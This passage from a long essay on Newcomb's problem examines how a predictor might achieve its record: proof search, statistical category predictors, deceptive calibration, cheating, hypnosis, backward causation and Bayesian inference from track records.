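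The agent looks first for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then for $1,000,000, then for $1,000 and finally for nothing. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. The predictor looks for a proof that the agent one-boxes or a proof that it two-boxes, and leaves the opaque box empty if it finds neither. The predictor can then reason as follows:

1. The predictor's own search is limited in length, so the agent can trace it from start to finish and prove whether the box is full.
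2. If the box is full, the agent can prove that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. It looks for that payoff first, so it takes both boxes.
3. If the box is empty, the agent can prove that two-boxing leads to $1,000, and it finds no proof of anything better. It takes both boxes again.
4. The agent therefore takes both boxes in either case, and the box should be empty.

This argument is short enough for the predictor to find, and it does not go through the agent's enormous search. It represents what the agent searches for, the order of the search, and how the agent acts on what it finds. An agent that used a different rule for acting on its proofs would require a different argument, so the predictor passes the test for modelling even though it has not run the agent.

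If the agent and the predictor swap proof systems and search limits, the agent does better. It proves that one-boxing leads to the million, takes one box and finds it full. In this case the predictor can prove what the agent does by writing out every step of the agent's computation, which amounts to a simulation. So a predictor that relies on proofs may in effect run the agent, or it may find an argument that makes running it unnecessary.

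*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a simpler game in which the weaker party also comes out ahead. A human and an agent each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The agent follows updateless decision theory, a close relative of functional decision theory, and can predict the human. The human has heard only that the agent is a very powerful predictor, and reasons that if they write 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1. They write 9, and the agent writes 1.

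The human's forecast is correct, but it is a much weaker case of modelling than the proof, because the human has an idea of how such agents reason but has not examined this one. If this agent had been disposed to refuse a single dollar, the human would still have written 9, and both would have received nothing.

### Dispositions, genes and nationalities

Some predictors look at the player's state before the player deliberates. According to Neal, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn holds that the decision already exists then as a latent view, which thinking about the problem only reveals. Neal replies that people can reconsider a view and arrive at quite a different one. Reading the earlier state is not modelling on either account. On Spohn's, the predictor has found the player's conclusion, like the friend who heard it announced. But if Neal is right, the predictor has found only a starting point,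 and it will make the same forecast for two players who start there and reason their way to different choices.

Another proposal, from Peter Slezak, is to predict the choice from electrical recordings of the brain, which can reveal some decisions 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of them. Neal thinks it ridiculous to leave less than half a second between prediction and choice. Such a signal also does not model the reasoning, since it appears when the reasoning is nearly over and indicates only the result.

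A distinction from Ahmed, quoted by Neal, helps to separate dispositions from deliberation. Suppose Alice and her partner in a Prisoner's Dilemma share some mechanism. If it works through Alice's inclination to take the money, the tickle defence applies, because she can notice the inclination before she decides. If they instead share a way of deliberating, she can find out where her deliberation will end only by deciding, because neither her initial beliefs and desires nor her inclinations along the way reveal it. A predictor that reads her inclination therefore has information she could also have had before choosing, while one that correctly models her deliberation can know her choice before she can.

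*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) gives further examples of predictors that don't need to represent the player's reasoning. One predictor knows how the player has acted before. Another has painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is the player's favourite colour and that the player will struggle not to pick it up. A third knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box.

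None of these predictors has anything that corresponds to a step in the player's argument. Two Scots get the same forecast even if one thinks the problem through and decides to take both boxes while the other decides to take one. The philosopher John Pollock imagined a predictor that relies on a gene variant, which inclines people toward one choice when they have not completely solved the problem. Two carriers who solve it differently also get the same forecast, however well the variant predicts on average.

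Many Scots reasoned about the boxes, and the predictor's figures for Scots would be different if they had generally reasoned differently. But the figures summarize how other people's reasoning came out. They would be the same for this Scot whatever this Scot thought, just as Sue's choice would be the same for Alice and for Mary.

There may be no exact point at which sorting players becomes modelling their reasoning, although sorting by nationality alone clearly isn't modelling and using a working replica clearly is. MacAskill describes a series of physical processes that runs from a mere statistical regularity to a full predictor, each process slightly more complicated and more like an agent than the last. Categories can be refined just as gradually. A predictor might sort players by nationality, then by the decision theory they prefer, and then by their answers to each of Nozick's arguments,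 by which point it would know much of what Omicron knows.

### Do two calculators run the same algorithm?

People also often describe modelling as the predictor running the same algorithm as the player. MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about whether it does. He compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign land that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 2 + 3, the ordinary calculator shows 5 and the foreign one shows −5.

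If the minus sign means the same thing in that land as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then gives the negative of the answer, so the two calculators run different algorithms. If the sign marks positive numbers there, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, and that whether they compute the same thing depends only on how we interpret their displays. He applies this even to a predictor that simulates the player, so whether the simulation runs the player's algorithm depends on how we interpret its outputs.

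One reader commented on the essay that the calculators are isomorphic and that this is enough. A player might output "two boxes" while the simulation outputs "deux boîtes". The player and the simulation may also differ in weight, speed and power consumption. None of these differences matters to the problem, so the sensible interpretation pairs the two outputs.

The set-up of Newcomb's problem gives this reply some support. Something, such as the pulse of current in Lewis's automated version, has to connect the predictor's output to the money. If a simulation's outputs were reversed, its builder would have to reverse the wiring too, or the million would go to two-boxers. The wiring therefore determines which output counts as a forecast of one-boxing, but not how the predictor produces that output, because a list of answers prepared in advance could send the same pulses.

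MacAskill's wider objection is that most accounts of physical computation rely on a mapping from physical states to computational ones, and many mappings are usually available. A single process may then count as running a great many algorithms at once, and some part of the US economy might happen to run the same algorithm as the player. The test for modelling excludes the economy, because it would have been the same if the player had reasoned differently. But the test also refers to the steps of someone's reasoning, and a determined sceptic could say that dividing a brain's activity into steps already requires interpretation.

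Abram Demski, a decision theory researcher who commented on a draft of the essay, accepted that functional decision theory needs a fact about which algorithm a process runs, but replied that he needs such a fact anyway. He needs it for self-location, the question of which of several possible observers one is, and for the view that minds are computations. If whether an organism is suffering depends on which computation is taking place in it, there must be a fact about which computation that is. Demski agreed that a successful account must not imply that every process runs countless algorithms at once, and he called this one of the main obstacles to finding one. His reply makes MacAskill's conclusion harder to accept for anyone who holds a computational theory of mind, but it doesn't supply the missing account, and someone who rejects such theories can accept the conclusion more easily.

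## Accurate prediction without modelling

A predictor can do well in Newcomb's problem without any view about which algorithm a brain runs. It can ignore the player's reasoning and use any trait that is more common among people who take one box than among people who take two. Neal describes such a category predictor in detail. It sorts players into groups by observable traits, learns how often each group takes one box, and predicts from those rates.

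Neal expects useful groups to be easy to find, because groups of people differ at least slightly, on average, in most things. Philosophy graduate students probably differ from other people in how much they like popcorn, how well they play backgammon and how often they tap their toes to music. It would be a coincidence if they took one box exactly as often as everyone else.

### Predicting from two groups

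Neal's simplest example has a large group, with 80 per cent of the population, and a small group with the other 20 per cent. In the large group 5 per cent of people take one box, and in the small group 55 per cent do. A population of 1,000 then looks like this:

| Group | Members | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| Small | 200 | 110 | 90 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 150 | 850 |

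The obvious strategy is to predict the more common choice in the player's group, which is two boxes for the large group and one box for the small group. This correctly predicts 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73.3 per cent) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89.4 per cent), for an overall accuracy of 87 per cent. That is only two percentage points better than predicting two boxes for everyone, which would miss every one-boxer. Under EDT, the expected value with this strategy is about $733,000 for one-boxing and $107,000 for two-boxing.

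Neal wants a single accuracy R for both choices, which the majority rule doesn't provide. The predictor can make the two accuracies equal by randomising. It still forecasts one box for everyone in the small group, and now also for a random 13.9 per cent of the large group. It correctly predicts five or six more one-boxers but gets about 105 more two-boxers wrong. Both accuracies are then 77.0 per cent, the highest equal accuracy possible with these groups. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $770,000 and two-boxing $231,000.

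Requiring equal accuracy lowers the overall hit rate from 87 to 77 per cent, and about 105 more two-boxers collect the million. Neal adopts this requirement mainly for simplicity, since EDT and CDT also disagree under the majority rule.

The same method works for any number of groups. Let w be a group's share of the population, q the proportion of its members who take one box, and p the probability that the predictor forecasts one box for a member. Summing over the groups, the accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers are

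R₁ = Σpqw / Σqw

R₂ = Σ(1 − p)(1 − q)w / Σ(1 − q)w

The predictor knows each w and q and chooses each p so that R₁ and R₂ are equal.

Sometimes this means forecasting the less common choice. In another of Neal's examples, a tenth of the population belongs to a group in which 40 per cent of people take one box, and nobody outside the group does. A majority rule would forecast two boxes for everyone. Suppose the predictor instead forecasts one box for a random 94.1 per cent of the group and two boxes for everyone else. It then correctly forecasts the choices of 94.1 per cent of one-boxers and the same share of two-boxers. About 59 per cent of its forecasts within the group are wrong, because most of the group takes both boxes. The predictor achieves this accuracy for each choice using only each player's group membership and a source of random numbers.

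EDT's recommendation also depends on what players know about the groups. Suppose a player in the two-group example knows that they belong to the large group and that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 13.9 per cent of it. They should then give the million a probability of 0.139 whatever they choose. EDT values one-boxing at $139,000 and two-boxing at $140,000, so it recommends two-boxing, as CDT does. If the player has no idea which group they are in and no other relevant information, the probability of a correct forecast is exactly 0.77 after either choice. Such ignorance is hard to believe when the groups depend on age or height, but easier to believe when they depend on brain volume or a gene variant like the one in Pollock's example.

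### Honest data from a dishonest experiment

The predictor has to find out how often each group takes one box. Neal doubts that it can just ask, because people often do something different from what they say they would do in a hypothetical case. The predictor needs to watch people who believe they face a real Newcomb problem, but it can't offer them one until it has the data to make good predictions.

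Neal's solution is for the predictor to deceive them. It tells a large sample from each group that its forecasts have some accuracy R, and then observes what they do. To make the claim convincing, it might bribe other people to say that they played in the past and it predicted their choices correctly. Neal grants that the scheme would be difficult, but only in the way that large deceptions ordinarily are.

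The announced accuracy may affect people's choices. If the predictor claims to be right 90 per cent of the time, the people who hear this may choose in ways that it can predict only 77 per cent of the time. The predictor then has to start again with new people and a lower figure, and these people may choose differently from the previous group. It can stop when it announces a figure that it can achieve with people who have heard that figure. Neal calls such a figure a self-consistent R.

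He admits that there might be no accuracy that is high enough for EDT and CDT to disagree and that remains true once people hear it. People who hear 0.7 might be predictable with an accuracy of only 0.65, people who hear 0.65 with an accuracy of only 0.6, and so on down to 0.5. He thinks this is unlikely. People may well take both boxes more often when they think the predictor is weak, but there is little reason to expect that to make them harder to predict. This guess seems right, but only the experiment could confirm it.

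Once the predictor has its rates, it can start playing honestly. It may still need false testimony to convince the first few players, because it has no record of real games. Later players can rely on the results of real games, so their belief in R is based on true evidence. The false list of successes shown to an early player might look the same as the genuine list shown to a later one.

Better accuracy usually requires narrower groups. One of Neal's groups consists of people born in North America who have not taken a philosophy course, are under 180 centimetres tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. Four yes-or-no traits like these define 16 groups. Some of the traits may influence the choice, but none has to. Height probably has little effect on how anyone thinks about the boxes, but shorter players are more likely to be women, and women and men may choose differently.

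Twenty such traits would define more than a million groups, and the predictor would have to observe hundreds of millions of people to measure every group directly. A statistical model can reduce the work. If the traits and the choice are related only in pairs, the model needs 231 parameters instead of about two million. The predictor could use the model to estimate each person's chance of one-boxing and sort people into bands of 0 to 10 per cent, 10 to 20 per cent and so on. It could then observe a fresh sample to find the true rate of one-boxing in each band. Those rates would be reliable even if the model were crude. Such a predictor may know a great deal about a player without representing the player's reasoning.

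### Shafir and Tversky's fictitious program

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published an experiment in 1992 that resembles the dishonest stage of Neal's scheme. After answering several dozen questions about Prisoner's Dilemmas, their 40 participants read that a program recently developed at MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their choice in one last problem. One box held 20 points, and the other held either 250 points or nothing. According to the instructions, 92 per cent of people who took only the uncertain box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17 per cent of those who took both.

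Sixty-five per cent of participants took one box and 35 per cent took both. Under EDT, one-boxing is the better choice if the stated figures are correct, since its expected value is 230 points, compared with 62.5 for two-boxing. But there was no program, and the success rates were invented. Shafir and Tversky don't report how they filled the uncertain box. Neal guesses that they always put the 250 points in it to avoid controversy. If so, every two-boxer found the 250 points.

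Shafir and Tversky afterwards looked for a rule that could have predicted the choices from the earlier answers, and found a simple one that was correct for 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. Neal points out that these figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, because Shafir and Tversky chose and tested it on the same 40 people. Predicting one box for everyone would have been correct for 65 per cent of them, so the rule's overall accuracy of roughly 70 per cent is not much better. Its similar accuracy for both kinds of chooser is more impressive. Neal thinks that Shafir and Tversky might have found a genuine predictor with an accuracy well above 0.5 if they had repeated the experiment with announced figures that the rule could match.

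The experiment did not pose a genuine Newcomb problem. The stated accuracy was 92 per cent for one-boxers and 83 per cent for two-boxers, which Neal considers a minor defect. A more serious defect is that the participants' confidence rested on a false statement. Only about a dollar was at stake, so participants may have cared about something other than the payoff, and they had little reason to question the claim or think for long. The whole session, including the earlier questions, took about 40 minutes. Participants also may not have had good reason to apply the stated accuracy to themselves.

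Ahmed also raised the possibility that participants assumed the program detected their initial inclinations. In that case, they could notice those inclinations themselves, and by the tickle defence EDT would recommend taking both boxes. Neal agrees that this would follow but sees little reason to think they assumed it, because they learned only that the program had analysed the pattern of their preferences, which could mean almost anything.

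### Scots, Norwegians and past choices

MacAskill's predictor is a category predictor that uses a single trait, whether the player is Scottish or English. The two groups needn't differ much for EDT to favour one-boxing. Suppose half the players are Scottish, and 60 per cent of Scots and 40 per cent of the English take one box. Predicting from nationality alone is then correct for 60 per cent of one-boxers and 60 per cent of two-boxers, so EDT values one-boxing at $600,000 and two-boxing at $401,000. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that most ways of predicting a choice likewise involve no modelling, and concludes that functional decision theory would recommend two-boxing in most Newcomb problems.

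In principle, a category predictor could even have a perfect record. In a town of Norwegians and Italians, for example, every Norwegian so far might have taken one box and every Italian both. A predictor that looked only at nationality would then never have been wrong. The townspeople could have chosen by careful argument, out of habit or by copying their neighbours, and the predictor wouldn't need to know which.

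The first Norwegian to take both boxes would break this record and leave with $1,001,000. Norwegians might start doing so if they learned about the pattern. A Norwegian who knows the predictor's method is in the same position as Cassandra's philosophy student, except that the opaque box is full. Both theories recommend taking the extra $1,000. So the pattern can last only if the Norwegians are unaware of it or follow neither theory.

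A predictor might also rely on what the player has done before, as in another of MacAskill's examples. Someone who has turned down small certain gains nine times out of ten will probably do so again, and a predictor can use this without knowing why. Neal's version of the problem gives the predictor slightly less evidence. Players care only about the money from the present game, so he expects that nobody can play more than once, because a repeat player might take one box now to earn a better forecast next time. A predictor could still use the player's choices in other situations, as Nozick's could.

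### Cheats, accomplices and easy players

A predictor can have an impressive record without forecasting anything. Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, surveyed a range of ways in which the predictor might have succeeded. In one, the predictor always puts the money in the closed box, and a hidden trapdoor removes it if the player takes both boxes. The predictor's record is then perfect, even with players who decide by flipping a coin.

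Phyllis McKay argued in 2004 that a sufficiently reliable predictor would undermine the player's belief that the choice has no influence on the box. The player might come to think that "some very cleverly arranged cheating" was going on. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, quotes this remark and objects that the story stipulates an inexplicable link between the choice and the forecast, and that McKay isn't free to remove the puzzle by inventing a mechanism. He borrows Richard Jeffrey's comparison of Newcomb problems to Escher's endless staircase and concludes that there is no right choice.

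Slezak is right that a story about a trapdoor is no longer Nozick's problem. But a person facing the boxes would have to rely on the evidence, and trickery is a much more familiar explanation of surprising success than an occult link. Even a player who trusted the predictor would need some reason to rule out trickery.

A predictor could also stage real games with accomplices who have agreed in advance what to choose, whereas the bribed witnesses in Neal's scheme only claim to have played. If it played 990 games with accomplices and 10 with genuine players, it could be wrong about every genuine player and still have a hit rate of 99 per cent. It could also leave the box empty for all the genuine players. A trapdoor and accomplices can therefore produce the same record, but a genuine one-boxer would get the million from a predictor that used a trapdoor and might get nothing from one that used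 accomplices.

A predictor with a little real skill can also improve its record by choosing its players. Suppose that 200 people in a population of 1,000 have firm views about Newcomb's problem, and that the predictor gets 97 per cent of them right. It can only guess about the other 800, and is correct for half of them. Its hit rate is 59 per cent if it plays with everyone, but 97 per cent if it plays only with people who have firm views.

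If the predictor screened its past players carefully, the 97 per cent figure is relevant to the present player if the predictor also examined that player and found a firm view, but not if it picked the player at random. Neal permits some selection, for example by age or by whether people have read a book on decision theory, but the remaining players must include some who are inclined to think carefully. Otherwise, he says, the problem philosophers have discussed for fifty-seven years would be about what people should do when they aren't going to think very much.

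Selecting among predictors can also produce an accurate record. If 1,024 people each forecast ten choices by flipping a coin, on average one of them will get all ten right. A player who hears only about that person will see a perfect record. Mackie includes sheer coincidence among his cases.

### Steering the choice

A predictor may be right because it has influenced the choice. MacAskill's predictor, for example, paints the transparent box in the player's favourite colour, predicts that the player will take both boxes, and leaves the opaque box empty. It could presumably steer other players toward taking only the opaque box by painting the transparent box a colour they dislike.

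The painted box example doesn't show that the predictor can foresee people's choices in general. If somebody else had painted the box at random, the predictor might do no better than chance. The example is also doubtful as a Newcomb problem for a player who notices the attraction and knows what the predictor has done, because the tickle defence then applies.

Mackie's version of steering is more extreme. His seer is a hypnotist who first decides whether to put the money in the closed box and then makes the player choose accordingly. This reverses the usual order, because the contents of the box now determine the choice. If the hypnosis always works, telling the player what would be rational is pointless, because the player can't act on the advice. If a few people can resist it, they should take both boxes. A player who feels an urge to take only the closed box but overcomes it will leave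 with both prizes.

Neal doesn't allow the predictor to hypnotise the player while examining them. The examination may affect the player's thinking only in mundane ways, such as by making them bored. He doesn't discuss paint on the boxes, but he separately requires that only the money matters to the player, which rules out anyone who cares more about a box's colour than about $1,000,000.

### Backward causation

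If a choice could influence the past, the player's decision to take one box might cause the million to have been in it. The predictor's record would then be excellent even though no one had predicted anything. Nozick excluded this possibility in 1969, and most later writers have followed him.

A story by the philosopher Michael Dummett shows how someone might come to believe in such influence. A tribe sends its young men on a lion hunt that takes six days, two of them for the journey home. The chief dances for all six days to make the men brave, although the hunting ends after the fourth. In his experience, the men have been brave whenever he danced to the end and not otherwise. He doesn't know how the latest hunt went until they return, so continuing to dance makes sense to him. He is in much the same position as a one-boxer who has seen the predictor's record and doesn't ask how it came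 about.

Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, retells Dummett's story and adds a more elaborate one set in a deterministic universe without quantum physics. On your birthday you find a £1,000 cheque on the kitchen table beside a box that looks empty. A note explains that the box contains a second cheque, too small to see, for either £1,000,000 or nothing. You have one minute to decide whether to take the £1,000. Dwarfs far smaller than any particle human instruments can detect wrote the note. They have measured the particles in your body and surroundings so precisely that they can calculate what you will do up to 24 hours ahead, and they wrote the tiny cheque almost a day before you read the note. Thousands of other people report the same experience, and the dwarfs have been right about all of them.

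Because the cheque is invisible, nobody can contradict the forecast by reading it in advance and then doing the opposite. The dwarfs also can't secretly steer the choice at the last minute, because their tiny pushes on human-sized particles take more than 24 hours to have a noticeable effect.

Schmidt argues that it would be natural for the player to say that their choice influences what the dwarfs wrote, and he calls this backward causation, but only in a specific sense. Neal replies that there is no backward causation in the ordinary sense, and his description fits the physics better, because the dwarfs measure an earlier state and calculate forward from it, as an astronomer does when predicting an eclipse. By the test for modelling, the dwarfs are running a simulation, since a player who was going to reason differently would have had differently arranged particles, which would have changed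 the result of the calculation.

### Can any situation fit the whole description?

Mackie thought that each way of explaining the seer's success conflicts with some part of the problem as Nozick meant it. His main cases can be set side by side:

| How the seer succeeds | Why it doesn't fit | What the player should do |
|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor | The choice affects the contents | Take one box |
| Backward causation | The choice affects the contents | Take one box |
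| Learning from the player's earlier games | Each choice affects later contents | Take one box |
| Irresistible hypnosis | The player has no free choice | Advice is pointless |
| Infallible psychology | The player's character already fixes the choice | Advice comes too late |
| Coincidence | Past success is no guide to this game | Take both boxes |
| Hypnosis or psychology that sometimes fails | The player may be able to escape the forecast | Take both boxes |

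Mackie adds that a player who can still shape their character before the seer examines it has good reason to become a one-boxer. If the seer can be fooled, it would be even better to look like a one-boxer, sincerely intend to take one box, and then change one's mind at the last minute. But none of these situations leaves both usual arguments intact. He concludes that no conceivable situation meets the full intended specification, and that the problem describes something that "simply cannot occur".

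Schmidt wrote his story partly to refute this claim. The dwarfs don't cheat, the cheque is already in the box, and their success is no accident. Mackie could answer that the dwarfs are a case of infallible psychology. If the particles already determine that you will leave the £1,000, it seems pointless to ask whether you should. Whether that answer works depends on whether a choice can be both determined and open to reasons. Neal thinks it can. He requires players to be free to reconsider, but only in the ordinary sense, which doesn't rule out determinism. He also notes that Mackie softened his view for cases where character influences the choice without fixing it.

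José Luis Bermúdez took up the question in an essay for the 2018 collection that Ahmed edited. According to Neal, he wasn't convinced that Mackie had covered every conceivable case. But he saw little point in inventing ever more elaborate explanations of a mysterious being's powers, and looked instead for Newcomb problems in ordinary life. *Against Newcomb*, a blog post that defends a similar conclusion, sets out his requirements. Applied to the boxes, they are that:

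- taking both boxes pays more whatever the forecast was;
- a correctly predicted one-boxer gets more than a correctly predicted two-boxer;
- the choice doesn't cause the forecast;
- the choice is nevertheless evidence about the forecast;
- EDT and CDT recommend different choices.

Bermúdez argued that none of the proposed real-life examples meets all five conditions. The smoking case fails because of a version of the tickle defence. To feel the conflict between EDT and CDT, a smoker must know how much they value smoking, and if the lesion works by making people like smoking, that value already includes its effect. *Against Newcomb* (2025) reports that he also rejected Lewis's Prisoner's Dilemma example, arguing that the prisoners' choices must be independent for it to be a dilemma between two players.

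Voting was a harder case for Bermúdez. Ahmed had cited Canada's 1992 referendum, in which students who planned to vote Yes expected a higher Yes vote than students who planned to vote No did. Students may have treated their own votes as evidence about other people's. Bermúdez replied that the Yes voters might have planned to vote that way because they already expected Yes to do well. He ended the essay with a challenge to describe a Newcomb problem fully and explain how a rational person could come to have the required probabilities.

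Neal offers the category predictor as an answer. The boxes are already filled, and the predictor uses no exotic technology and succeeds for an ordinary statistical reason. Players can know exactly how much they value money and still not know how often people in their group take one box. The weak point is still that players' private knowledge may keep them from applying the predictor's general accuracy to themselves.

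*Against Newcomb* makes a more general objection that would also apply to Neal's predictor. The post argues that to be in Newcomb's problem, a player must know, without relying on evidence about what they will choose, that the forecast will match their choice, and that nobody can know this. If some mechanism guarantees the match by fixing the choice in advance, the player has no decision to make, and if the player's deliberation could still go either way, nothing guarantees the match.

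The argument is stronger against a perfect predictor than against one that is right 77 per cent of the time. Someone can know that a weather forecast is right on 77 per cent of wet days and 77 per cent of dry days without having seen tomorrow's forecast or knowing whether it will rain. Similarly, players who don't know their own group can know, before they decide, that Neal's predictor correctly predicts 77 per cent of one-boxers and 77 per cent of two-boxers. EDT still applies, even though they have no guarantee that the prediction will match their choice.

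Neal's answer to Mackie is limited in a similar way. Mackie was writing about a seer who had correctly predicted everyone so far, but Neal's realistic examples have accuracies closer to 70 per cent. Neal argues that a predictor could be almost never wrong only by simulating the player's thoughts, not by relying on categories.

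## What a track record shows about the method

If only a simulation could be right almost every time, a player might be able to work out the predictor's method from its record. Neal allows for this when he discusses players who know that the predictor simulates them. They may have inferred it from an accuracy that nothing else would explain. In full, the inference is:

1. The predictor's record is excellent.
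2. A predictor would be likely to have such a record only if it modelled its players' reasoning.
3. So this predictor probably models its players.
4. So it has probably modelled you.

Step 1 is justified only if the record covers enough one-boxers as well as two-boxers, and nobody has left out the failures. Most of the dispute is about step 2. But step 3 wouldn't follow even if the first two steps were true, because it also depends on how probable modelling was before anyone looked at the record. Suppose modelling makes the record a thousand times more likely than guesswork does. If modelling was a million times less probable than guesswork to begin with, guesswork is still a thousand times more probable.

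Step 4 is doubtful because a predictor may model some players and not others. Suppose it predicts 95 players in 100 from what they have already said about the problem, and simulates the other five. It does model players, but a player who knows only this much has a 5 per cent chance of having been simulated. Players should put the figure lower if they have defended two-boxing in print for thirty years, and higher if they often change their minds about the problem.

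Writers have drawn different conclusions about the predictor's method from the same sort of record. Shafir and Tversky, whom Neal (2006) quotes, thought there were two interpretations if no trickery was involved. The predictor might be "simply an excellent judge of human character", working from facts such as gender, background and appearance, or it might have supernatural powers. Pollock assumed that the predictor must rely on some objective cue, such as a gene, a set of personality traits or an early childhood experience. Neal, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, called simulation the only plausible mechanism.

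### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a player considers four explanations of the record. The predictor may be a simulator with an accuracy of 0.999, a category predictor with an accuracy of 0.8, a better one with an accuracy of 0.95, or a cheat with a hidden trapdoor, who is always right. Before seeing any games, the player gives simulation a probability of 0.001, cheating 0.01, the weaker category predictor 0.6 and the better one 0.389. All these numbers are made up for illustration.

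To apply Bayes's rule, the player multiplies each starting probability by the chance that such a predictor would produce the record, then divides each product by the sum of them all. After 100 correct forecasts in 100 games, the product for the simulator is 0.001 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0009. For the better category predictor it is 0.389 × 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0023. For the cheat it is still 0.01, because a cheat was certain to succeed.

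| Explanation | Accuracy | Before any games | After 100 right in 100 | After 1,000 right in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.999 | 0.1% | 6.9% | 3.5% |
| Weaker category predictor | 0.8 | 60% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Better category predictor | 0.95 | 38.9% | 17.4% | almost 0 |
| Cheat | 1.0 | 1% | 75.7% | 96.5% |

The first 100 games make simulation almost 70 times as probable as it was, but they raise the probability of cheating by a slightly larger factor, and cheating was already ten times as probable as simulation at the start. The simulator's probability peaks at about 7.8 per cent after roughly 150 games and then declines, because a simulator should make a mistake about once in 1,000 forecasts. It has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 games without one.

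A single mistake can therefore be good evidence for simulation. If the record is 999 right in 1,000, a cheat who never fails is impossible, the category predictors are far behind, and the simulator has nearly all the probability. One mistake in 100 games has a different effect. It also eliminates the cheat, but the better category predictor then has over 99 per cent, because it started out 389 times as probable as the simulator and a record of 99 in 100 favours the simulator by only about three to one. (A careful cheat would arrange to fail now and then.)

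If the player can rule out cheating, a faultless record is much stronger evidence of simulation. The probability that the predictor is a simulator is then 28 per cent after 100 faultless games and 98 per cent after 200. Simulation becomes more probable than the better category predictor after 119 games.

That success depends on the example's assumption that no category predictor does better than 0.95. Suppose the player also considers one with an accuracy of 0.999, the same as the simulator's, and gives the two equal starting probabilities. Both are equally likely to produce any given number of hits and misses, so the record can't change the ratio of their probabilities. With cheating excluded, each ends up near 50 per cent, and a million more games would leave them there. If the player had initially thought the new category predictor ten times as probable as the simulator, the odds would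 stay at ten to one. So step 2 needs a reason from outside the record to think that methods without modelling can't be this accurate.

### Telepathy and a little mirror

*Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of a probability textbook by the physicist Jaynes, describes a reported case in which remarkable success is mainly evidence of deception. Gloria Stewart guessed cards in a telepathy experiment, with a one in five chance of being right each time. She was right 9,410 times in 37,100 trials, nearly 26 standard deviations above the 7,420 expected by chance. If chance and telepathy were the only possible explanations, and telepathy were not extremely improbable to begin with, the experiment would raise telepathy's probability to a decimal starting with more than a hundred nines.

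Jaynes still didn't believe that Mrs Stewart was telepathic. He added what he called deception hypotheses, a broad label that covers honest recording errors, a small mirror the experimenters failed to notice, the omission of Mrs Stewart's bad days, and deliberate fraud. Any of these could have produced the reported scores about as easily as telepathy could, so the scores aren't evidence for telepathy over them, and Jaynes thought each was more probable than telepathy from the start. Better scores would have made chance even less credible without making telepathy more probable relative to deception, so they would only have strengthened his belief in deception.

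The same reasoning can mislead people whose starting probabilities are wrong. Jaynes points out that in Laplace's youth, educated people dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as ignorant folklore, and changed their minds only after a fall at Laigle in 1803 left fragments for French scientists to study. Similarly, when Jaynes and G. L. Bretthorst found a way of analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude, other researchers didn't believe them at first. Jaynes and Bretthorst won people over by giving away their programs, so that doubters could try the method on data they chose themselves.

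Simulating a person is perhaps less far-fetched than telepathy, at least if the predictor is a visitor from another planet, as in some Newcomb stories. The result in the example above depends on whether simulation starts out more or less probable than cheating. If the player had given cheating a starting probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the probability of simulation would be about 79 per cent after 1,000 faultless games. Writers of thought experiments usually get this effect by stipulating that there is no trickery, but someone who met the boxes in real life would have no such assurance. One reader of Aaronson's 2005 blog post on the problem wrote that, after watching 100 successful test rounds, he would either commit himself to a psychiatric hospital or conclude that the being was a good stage magician. Another appealed to Occam's razor, arguing that it is simpler to suppose that the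 predictor can change the contents after the choice than that it can simulate a whole person.

### Does near-perfect accuracy need a simulation?

Neal's argument for step 2 concerns accuracies of around 0.9999. He expects category predictors to improve as they take more traits into account, but he thinks this improvement eventually stops. If the traits include fine details of brain anatomy, perhaps down to the strengths of individual synapses, every player is very different from everyone the predictor has seen before, so a statistical method has no general pattern in past players to extend to the new one. To use the information, the predictor has to know how brains work and calculate what this brain will do.

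Some choices also depend on accidents during the deliberation, such as a memory surfacing or a pencil lead breaking. A predictor couldn't foresee these from the player's age, education or opinions, but might by simulating the player and the room. In the 2006 paper, Neal put the burden on anyone who wants to treat the problem as a serious paradox to give at least a hint of how such accurate predictions could arise without simulation or backward causation. This is a fair challenge, though the lack of a known alternative is weaker evidence than a proof that none exists.

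The argument depends on some players being this sensitive to accidents, but a small share is enough. Let h be that share, and suppose that a predictor that doesn't simulate can only guess what these players will do. It will get half of them wrong, so its accuracy can't be higher than 1 − h/2. It therefore can't reach 0.9999 if more than one player in 5,000 is this sensitive. The threshold is one in 500 for an accuracy of 0.999 and one in ten for 0.95. If sensitive players still favour one option by 80 to 20, the predictor can do better than guess, and the threshold for 0.9999 becomes one in 2,000.

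More than one careful thinker in 2,000 could plausibly go either way. Whether one in ten could is less certain, because many people's answers seem stable. Neal himself says that people persist in mistakes about decision theory for decades, despite careful thought. A predictor could infer such people's choices from their publications, or by asking them only whether the boxes' contents are already fixed. A reader of Aaronson's post similarly argued that if the solution it proposed became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a player knew and accepted it.

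People's views on Newcomb's problem do change. Aaronson reports that he dismissed the setup as contradictory before he became a one-boxer. But a change of mind over several years doesn't hinder a predictor that examines the player an hour before the choice. A predictor without a simulation is limited by the number of people who might change their minds within that hour, which nobody seems to have measured. It could also avoid such people by choosing whom to play with.

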